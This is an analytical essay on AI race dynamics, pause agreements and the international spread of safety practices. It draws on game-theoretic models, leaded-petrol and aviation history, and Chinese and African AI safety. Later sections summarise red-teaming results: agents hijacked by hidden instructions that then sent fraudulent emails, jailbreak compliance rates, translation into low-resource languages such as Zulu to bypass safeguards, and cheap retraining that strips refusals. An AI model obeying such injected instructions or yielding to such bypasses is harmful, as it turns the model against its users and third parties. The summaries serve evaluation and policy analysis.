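More information can make this race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the less a team can gain by skipping precautions compared with being good at building AI. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| *μ* | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
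|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A team that does not know whether it is strong or weak sees an even chance of winning, so cutting safety may only spoil a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also drop their precautions if they are close in capability. For large *μ*, close pairs are much more common than pairs of weak teams.

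When enmity is low, making capabilities public can lower the chance of disaster rather than raise it. With *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, the chance falls from 78% to 67%. Adding competitors usually increases the danger. In the public case with *μ* and *e* at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

This model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two rival states, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

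*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. Cutting safety gains a state little when *m* is 1 but a lot when *m* is 20, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, public information is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Followers have repeatedly caught up with leading AI models within months, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. That could change if AI begins to speed up its own development.

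The danger grows if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to overall safety, they choose safety levels 45% lower than when only the winner's safety matters. The exception is a race mild enough for both to be fully safe. Each state's precautions protect against only half of the danger, so it gains less from them. This version seems to fit AI better, because several companies in both the United States and China run powerful models at the same time.

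Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The case shows that a false belief about a rival can drive a race, but a few chosen examples aren't enough to test a model.

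### When safer technology invites more risk

Making a technology safer doesn't always reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how a technology works. At any moment, each state can use its most powerful version, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

Suppose the powerful version of an AI system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and the weaker version has a 5% chance. A cautious state uses the weaker one. Researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 15%, and the state decides this is safe enough and switches to it. The research has tripled the risk the state takes. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It happens only when danger was keeping the state from using the powerful version. Bitter enemies may already be using their most powerful versions, in which case any safety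 improvement lowers the risk.

Their model also gives reason to doubt that a narrow lead is always worse than a wide one. When enmity is high, a capable follower may gamble on technology it barely understands because it is unlikely to win otherwise. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with less risk, so the danger falls. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower holds back until it catches up, and then the danger rises. Keeping a capable and hostile rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than either a tie or a lead so wide that the rival gives up.

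A follower might also agree not to pursue one dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager examine such pacts in *The IAEA Solution*. When the rewards for being first are high, a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

### Twelve months to close a six-month gap

These models treat the lead as fixed or let it change in a few large steps. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tracks the lead month by month in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). At full speed the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower starts at −0.0585, which is where the leader was six months earlier.

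Gan's equation for the follower is

monthly progress = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, which covers everything the follower learns from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap, about 10.6%. At the start, it adds 0.106 × 0.0585, or about 0.0062, to the follower's capability in a month, while the follower's own research adds about 0.0014. Diffusion therefore accounts for about 81% of the follower's initial progress.

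Now suppose the leader halts completely. Running the equation forward with Gan's values gives this path:

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0585 | 0.0062 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.0385 | 0.0041 | 0.0018 |
| 6 | 0.0229 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 |
| 9 | 0.0105 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 |

The follower needs twelve months to make the progress that the leader made in six. At first it advances by 0.0076 a month, as fast as the leader did at the same point. The leader then sped up to 0.0123 a month, but the follower slows to 0.0032 because it has less and less left to learn from the leader. Its own research speeds up as its computing power grows and its models improve, but not enough to make up for the loss.

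Gan took both inputs, the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In a simpler version with constant research speed, a four-month lag would imply that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how much Chinese developers copy from American ones.

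A leader can pause for much less time if its follower can keep pace without copying it. Once the leader stops, a follower that is six months behind and relies entirely on its own research catches up in six months. If it also has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months.

### Slowdowns that can raise the risk

A leader can slow down and still stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, keeping that pace takes only about 0.86% of the leader's computing power, compared with the 50% it uses for capability research at full speed. But the leader would take nearly four years to finish instead of 18 months, and the follower would have almost caught up by then.

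Gan assumes that using a powerful model and training a stronger one are both dangerous, and that safety research reduces both dangers. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe while the follower races at full speed. The middle column assumes that the danger ends for both countries when the first reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because that country can then defend everyone. The last column assumes that the danger continues until both get there.

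| Leader's policy | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger ends when both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause that continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Full-speed research, with safety raised to 25% at customers' expense | 57% | 99% |
| Researchers may use only an older model | 87% | 97% |
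| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

Without a follower, the risk ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. With a follower racing, both measures raise the global chance in the middle column. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when its models are powerful and the monthly danger is high. The follower then catches up, so the world spends longer with two very dangerous programmes instead of one. Keeping research low throughout spreads the delay over less dangerous stages.

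But these two policies backfire only under the assumption in the middle column. If the danger continues until both countries finish, neither policy is worse than racing, and even a year's pause by the leader achieves little. Nobody knows whether reaching the top first protects everyone, and a government would need to know that before it could use Gan's ranking.

### Why a pause agreement could run out of time

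The United States and China could pause together, which would keep the gap between them fixed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Under its plan, the two countries would reach an agreement in 2029, stop advancing their models in 2035 and start again five years later. Each would declare its computing power and let inspectors check its data centres.

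Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to overtake the leader's frozen models. The follower needs 12 months if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause but only 5.7 months if it starts two years in. The later the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to detect it and restart its own research.

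Gan assigns invented values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time, or 1.0 if its rival catches it and restarts. Complying is at least as good as cheating only if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching a cheat within the window (0.7 divided by 2.2). A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring for the same chance, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

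| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Is the agreement worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 in month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time falls to about 6.9 months. From then on, at least one country would rather race than pay it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after catching the other country cheating, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.

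Closer rivals find it harder to agree to a pause. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and trails by six months, no agreement can start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. A narrow lead could therefore make a pause harder to sustain and also make each country more tempted to cut corners.

Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader racing alone comes from the AI Futures Project's example, Gan has no evidence for the values that countries place on survival and control, and month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The agreement example also assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, while the rest of the study assumes 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter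 it from cheating at first. The agreement becomes workable only in month 6.1, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and fails again in month 10.4.

The general point is more robust than the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, the time each country has to react can change even if the gap between their models stays the same. An agreement that also limited new data centres would address this directly, though Gan's model doesn't include that option.

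### Anthropic's six-week delay

A leading developer recently slowed down slightly on its own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

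The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. One large training run starts later, but Anthropic's other research continues.

Rules about how companies use their models may gain more time than a late start. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a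 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

This waiting period closely resembles the rule about older models in Gan's table. When only the leader followed that rule, global risk rose in one version of the scenario. This is a reason to prefer a rule that covers developers in both countries, but it isn't a strong argument against the proposal, since Gan's result depends on an uncertain assumption about how the danger ends.

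If the delay set Anthropic back by only a few days of progress, it is weak evidence against Armstrong and colleagues' model. The model predicts that a leader with no lead will take no precautions, and OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's in November. Anthropic took a precaution anyway, but losing a few days would have barely weakened its position. Those two or three days also don't measure the delay's effect on safety. If better security stops someone from stealing the next model, six weeks of work could matter far more than when a dangerous capability arrives.

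### Foreign competition as an argument against limits

Companies and governments often cite foreign rivals when they oppose restrictions on AI. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The next month OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lost the right to use copyrighted works. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries.

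People who favour slowing down also use this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress but warned that simply not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly for the same reason. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They concluded that the US government should support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

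The same short lead can therefore support opposite policies. Amodei thinks it leaves room for reasonable precautions. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the argument that the United States has enough of an advantage to take them and has other ways to restrain China, such as export controls. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. They disagree more about how hard the safety problem is than about China. The lead is long enough if safety work needs only a few extra months, but no plausible lead would cover a decade of it.

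Gan's scenario supports using foreign competition as an argument against some limits, but not all. If the leader alone paused for a long time, it would lose its lead. But shifting computing power from customers to safety research, so that safety's share rises from 5% to 25%, doesn't slow research, and it lowers the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 57% if the danger ends when the first country finishes. Gan doesn't account for the company's lost revenue, which might eventually limit the chips it could buy. Many tests and security measures would also take only days or weeks. A company that opposes these by pointing to China needs to show that they would slow it down enough to matter.

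People who make this argument also tend to treat a country as a single competitor. By Amodei's figures, an American company's closest rivals are other American companies. A national law that made them all wait would keep their order, and the relevant lead would then be the six to 12 months over China instead of the few weeks or months between American companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead over the nearest rival allows more safety. A domestic rule could therefore remove much of the pressure to take risks without any agreement with China, as long as the delay is shorter than the lead.

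### Are the rivals really racing?

All these models assume that each side is trying to win, and governments have been wrong about this before. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would do so first. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. China's leaders may care more about using AI throughout the economy than about building superintelligence first. If so, an American sprint could draw them into a race, because, as *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out, what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

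Even real rivals may hold back if they fear the technology more than they fear each other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while remaining enemies, and in September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In the models, a disaster hurts everyone equally, which gives each side some reason for caution. The models may understate that caution if leaders think a disaster would be much worse than losing, or overstate it if leaders doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. Fear of a disaster leads to mutual restraint only if both governments have it and each knows that the other does.

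A wide lead has its own dangers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead chooses complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is that they slow it down. Real precautions also take money and staff time, and a company with no serious competitor may see little reason to spend either. Amodei argues that competition can raise standards. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. This is Anthropic's account of its own influence, but it describes a pressure that a company without competitors would not face.

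The follower may also refuse to accept a wide lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that if a new technology is about to shift the balance of power, a rival may attack to prevent that shift. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable follower takes a less drastic gamble and uses a system it doesn't understand, because waiting looks like certain defeat. So if the American government wants a longer lead to let its companies be careful, it has to consider how China would respond to falling behind.

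## Do safety practices spread along with the technology?

Safety practices often reach a country long after the technology does. They spread faster when they are built into the product, or when other countries can exclude anyone who doesn't follow them. A hosted chatbot's filters, for example, apply wherever people use it. Risk assessments, safety tests and the expertise to carry them out have spread much more slowly than AI models.

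### Thirty-five years to get lead out of petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it made engines run more smoothly. They had early warning of the danger in 1924, when an accident at an additive plant in New Jersey killed five workers and left 35 others with serious nerve damage (Umeda 2022, *The History of the Elimination of Leaded Gasoline*). New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years. But sales recovered, and by the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead, which harms children's brains.

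Japan was the first country to remove lead from petrol completely. The public demanded action in 1970, after reports of high lead levels in the blood of people living near a busy Tokyo crossing. Later tests cast doubt on those reports, but carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol, because they expected stricter American limits on exhaust fumes and were preparing technology that needed lead-free fuel. Japan's regular petrol was lead-free from 1975 and all its road petrol from 1986.

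In the United States, carmakers met the new limits with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes but are ruined by lead. Filling stations therefore began selling unleaded petrol in 1974, and the final ban on leaded petrol followed in 1996, according to *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011), an evaluation for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Countries without strict exhaust rules had no converters to protect. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Many Western European countries were still phasing it out around 2000, so UNEP's statement that most rich countries had banned it by the 1980s puts the bans too early.

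Removing lead from petrol cost little. It added one or two US cents to the price of a litre, and a study in Thailand valued the health benefits at $280 million and the costs at $8 million. The main obstacles were that many officials did not know how harmful lead was, and others were unsure what could replace it (EPA). Some refineries also needed new equipment, and people who sold lead had a financial reason to resist. Innospec, the only remaining maker of the additive, admitted paying Iraqi officials $150,000 in 2006 to keep a competing product out of the country's refineries (U.S. Department of Justice, *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations*).

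Late countries moved quickly once they started. In 2001 representatives of 25 sub-Saharan African countries met in Dakar and promised to remove lead from gasoline by 2005, and the whole region had done so by 1 January 2006. That took less than five years. Japan took 16 and the United States 23, counting from each government's first limits. A campaign led by UNEP, which cost only about $6 million, gave officials technical help and published maps that embarrassed the countries still using lead. The EPA's evaluators assumed that the campaign had worked and relied mostly on interviews with people involved, so they can't show how many countries would have changed anyway. Algeria was the last country to remove lead, in July 2021, 35 years after Japan.

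### Turning planes away

Airlines faced more direct pressure. Fifty-two countries met in Chicago in 1944 and created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards. Each government supervises its own airlines, and for decades other governments mostly trusted it to do so. In 1991 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to check. Nine of the first 15 countries it visited did not supervise their airlines adequately, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors. The United States refused to admit new airlines from those countries but let existing ones keep flying, partly because it feared retaliation.

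It soon became stricter. Li (1994) told Congress in *Aviation Safety* that 17 of 30 countries now met the standards and four met them in part. Airlines from the other nine could no longer fly their own planes to the United States. Some of those nine countries had no safety inspectors or no aviation regulations at all, half a century after the Chicago meeting. A year earlier, by the figures in GAO's *Aviation Safety*, only 10 of 26 countries had passed. Only four more countries were assessed in the following year, so at least three that had not passed before must have reached the standard in that time.

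Agreeing on standards therefore achieved much less than checking whether countries met them and denying access to those that failed. But the threat of losing access works only on countries whose airlines want to fly to America, and progress elsewhere has been slow. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* covers 159 countries, which on average met 62% of its requirements in 2014 and 69% in 2024. Governments in West and Central Africa met 83% of the requirements for aviation law, above the world average of 78%, but only 36% of those for resolving safety problems, compared with 57% worldwide. A government can copy another country's law in a few months, but it may need years to train inspectors and must then pay them enough to stay.

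Governments also have less reason to improve if improving won't earn them access. According to a paper submitted to ICAO, some countries do not recognise airlines and other aviation businesses from developing countries even when those countries comply with the standards.

Leaded petrol and aviation differ mainly in who gets hurt and who can prevent it. A badly maintained plane endangers people at its destination, and the authorities there can refuse to let it land. Leaded petrol mostly poisoned people in the country that burned it, so other countries had less reason to intervene and little power to do so. AI can do both kinds of harm. A faulty diagnostic model hurts patients at the hospital that uses it, while criminals can use a model without safeguards to attack people anywhere. Unlike an airline, a criminal who has downloaded a model doesn't need another country's permission to use it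 against people there.

### Which developers have adopted the new practices?

Leading AI companies now publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries, including China's Z.ai, promised to publish such frameworks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed had done so by the following year, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

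The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for stricter control of AI, provides the broadest comparison by asking an independent panel to grade developers. The table combines the panel's grades for two subjects in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) with the overall results of the next edition, as reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

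| Developer | Home country | Safety framework, December 2025 | Information sharing, December 2025 | Overall score out of 4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | A- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | B | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D- | Between 0.65 and 2.01 |
| Z.ai | China | D- | C- | Between 0.65 and 2.01 |
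| Alibaba | China | F | D+ | Between 0.65 and 2.01 |
| xAI | United States | D+ | C | 0.65 (fail) |
| DeepSeek | China | F | C- | 0.47 (fail) |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (fail) |

Three American companies lead on safety, but nationality explains little about how the others rank. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe. Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of xAI, and in December both Z.ai and DeepSeek got a better grade than Meta for sharing information. The Chinese companies were weakest on safety frameworks. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers about how it builds its models, but had no published plan for what to do if one became dangerous.

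These grades mostly reflect what companies disclose. Fortune (2025) reported that in December the panel relied on public documents and a survey that only five of the eight companies answered. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes little could therefore get a poor grade. eWeek also notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model behaves in use.

Followers are copying safety practices that the leaders have begun to weaken. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the panel's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. A Chinese or French company that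 bases its rules on theirs in 2026 will end up with looser rules than if it had done so two years earlier.

In China, state-backed bodies do much of the safety work that American companies do themselves. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a detailed framework for managing severe risks, and the laboratory also released test results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in Ding's ChinAI newsletter. In July 2026 Concordia launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks, and Concordia's *AI Safety in China* noted that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

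Chinese institutions rank the dangers differently from American safety researchers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank accepts that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but gives this risk medium-to-low priority because it thinks it is unlikely to happen soon. Concordia wants China to take AI safety seriously and helped write the Shanghai framework, so it has some reason to highlight progress, though it also reports gaps.

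Chinese authorities can spread practical advice quickly when they choose to. In 2026 officials became worried about OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can operate its user's computer. The Ministry of State Security issued guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's nickname. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the title passed a million views on one social network, and people forwarded a newspaper's report of a separate official warning more than 100,000 times. Those figures measure attention, some of which may have come from the unusual title rather than interest in the advice. The country's main AI standards body then drafted a guide covering the agent's use from installation to removal.

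### What safety tests of Chinese models found

A company can publish a good framework and still release a model that helps criminals, so direct tests are better evidence. In September 2025 the US government's CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, were on average 12 times as likely to obey these instructions as those running on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. CAISI also made openly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

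CAISI is not a neutral tester. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American companies, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The comparison also favoured the American models in one way, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their published weights, without any filters DeepSeek may add to its own chatbot, while most American models were available only as hosted services. The results therefore partly reflect the difference between open and hosted models.

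There are still good reasons to believe in a substantial gap. In safety results published in *Nature* the same month, DeepSeek itself rated R1 as only moderately safe on its own and safer behind an external filter, which people who download the weights do not get. The Chinese think tank that ranked loss of control so low also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and it has no obvious reason to favor American companies.

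The American advantage is only a matter of degree, since Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. CAISI's figures are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released much stronger models since. The tests of Kimi K3 that the British and American institutes published in July 2026 can't update the comparison, because they measured how well the model can carry out an attack rather than how readily it refuses an ordinary user's harmful request.

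### When a model arrives where nobody can test it

Suppose a software firm in Addis Ababa downloads an open-weight Chinese model, adapts it to Amharic and sells it to hospitals. The developer chose the training data and safeguards, but its licence probably disclaims all responsibility for what happens after release. The firm changed the model but may not know how to test it for dangerous behaviour. The health ministry could require tests before any hospital buys the system, but it would need people who can run them. In practice, testing may be left to doctors, who would discover the model's mistakes while treating patients.

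Safety may also have little influence on which model the firm picks. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment says African developers choose between American and Chinese models on the practical grounds of affordability, access and agency. A cheap model that runs on local machines does well on all three, even if its developer has a poor safety grade.

Safeguards can weaken when people use a language with little training data. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into several such languages and gave them to GPT-4. The model complied with 53% of the requests in Zulu, compared with fewer than 1% in English. An attacker who tried four such languages would have succeeded with 79% of the requests. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and developers have since worked on this weakness. In a 2025 exercise, safety institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten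 languages, including Swahili, and found that the safeguards were on average only slightly weaker outside English. The exercise did not include Amharic, so the Ethiopian ministry would still have to test the safeguards in that language itself.

Anyone who has the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 retraining the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. The Addis Ababa firm could weaken the safeguards accidentally. In the same year, another team retrained a smaller Llama 2 on a harmless, widely used set of instructions, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3% to about 16%. A firm that teaches a model Amharic should therefore repeat the original developer's safety tests afterwards, because good results for the downloaded version may no longer apply.

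Developers can build at least one safeguard into a model's weights. In 2025 EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained small models on data filtered to remove material useful for making biological weapons. Extensive attempts to retrain the models failed to give them this knowledge, and the filtering did little harm to their general ability. A safeguard like this reaches every country where someone downloads the model, including countries with no evaluators. It is far from complete, because the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. The results also may not hold for large models.

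### Is it safer to adopt a technology late?

A country that adopts a technology late can learn from other countries' accidents. By the time African governments acted on leaded petrol, researchers had measured the harm, refiners had learned to make petrol without lead, and officials elsewhere could explain how they had managed the change. A hospital in Ethiopia could wait for clinics in richer countries to find out where an AI system fails, then buy a corrected version along with the rules for using it.

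But countries can learn from accidents elsewhere only when a use reaches them late. ChatGPT spread to most countries almost at once, so few could first learn from chatbot accidents elsewhere. AI models also change much faster than petrol did, so a rule based on past accidents may not cover newer agents. Late adopters will probably learn most about uses that spread slowly, such as medical diagnosis, which regulators and hospitals elsewhere take years to approve and adopt.

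The opposing view is that countries trying to catch up have no time for caution. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) looked for this attitude in 35 speeches and other public statements by African governments and the African Union, and in 13 national AI strategies. All 13 strategies gave economic development a high priority. The paper rated attention to safety as high in two (Nigeria's and Morocco's), medium or medium-high in five and low in six.

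Most of the risks the governments discussed were familiar, such as disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs. They gave little attention to dependence on foreign technology, the concentration of power in a few companies, or the dangers of more advanced AI. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high for safety but its leaders' statements scored low, so a written strategy can be a poor guide to what politicians emphasise. The ratings are the two researchers' judgements of a small set of documents, and they measure what governments say in public, not what officials do.

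One explanation is that safety is a luxury governments can afford only after they have provided clinics, schools and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in this but think it incomplete for two reasons. First, the harms have already begun, with altered audio clips and automated accounts inflaming ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. Second, politics partly creates the choice between safety and growth, because large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent.

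The point about present harms is convincing, but it mainly supports spending to reduce those harms. It does not show that a health ministry with too few nurses should pay for tests of whether AI could escape human control. The claim about companies' influence is plausible, but we can't tell from the speeches and strategies who shaped them.

Older technologies provide stronger evidence against the luxury argument. African countries removed lead from petrol while they were still poor, because it was cheap and they got help. Aviation safety doesn't simply follow income either. Rwanda passes the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), while a group of much richer island states in the eastern Caribbean does not. Poor countries can therefore adopt a safety practice early when it is cheap, proven and plainly useful to them. Checking a diagnostic model on a few hundred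 local patients' records might qualify. Testing whether a frontier model can help make biological weapons does not, because it is expensive and few people anywhere know how to do it.

### The network of safety institutes

Governments that can't test models alone could rely on others' results. In November 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests, such as the test in ten languages. But the network can't make a developer hand over a model.

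Most countries are not members. The founders did not include China, whose AI developers are the closest behind the leaders, or the United Arab Emirates, which has the highest share of people using AI. No Latin American country took part. Kenya was still the only African member in 2026. Iluobe and Selvan consider this a serious problem because tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to places with different languages, infrastructure and public services.

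China created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025 (Longterm Wiki). It later hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at China's main AI conference, where the government also proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the proposal's details and timetable as still vague.

Direct cooperation between the two countries would also face a practical difficulty. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models, and responsibility in China is similarly divided. Chinese officials who wanted to share a worrying test result might not know whom to call.

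Smaller countries could follow aviation's model of safety oversight, which does not depend on Washington or Beijing. Under ICAO rules, a government that lacks inspectors can delegate the work to a regional body or another country, but it remains responsible for safety at home. East African governments could similarly share an AI evaluation centre, perhaps building on Kenya's place in the network. The centre would not need to repeat every test that richer countries have run, so it could concentrate on what they are unlikely to check, such as whether a model still refuses dangerous requests in Amharic, or whether a hospital system still works after a local firm has retrained it.

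## How far can one country's AI rules reach?

A government can change how foreign companies behave if those companies want its customers. In 2022 the European Union passed a law requiring new phones to charge through a USB-C port. Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023, probably because a separate European model would have cost more than it saved. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term **Brussels effect** for the way a large market's rules become normal practice in countries whose governments never passed them. With AI, this effect could give people in Addis Ababa some of the benefit of safety tests that their own government can't run.

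Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be too valuable to abandon, and its regulators need the skill and power to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere and must govern something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers rather than investors' money. Finally, companies must find it impractical to make a separate version of the product for the strict market.

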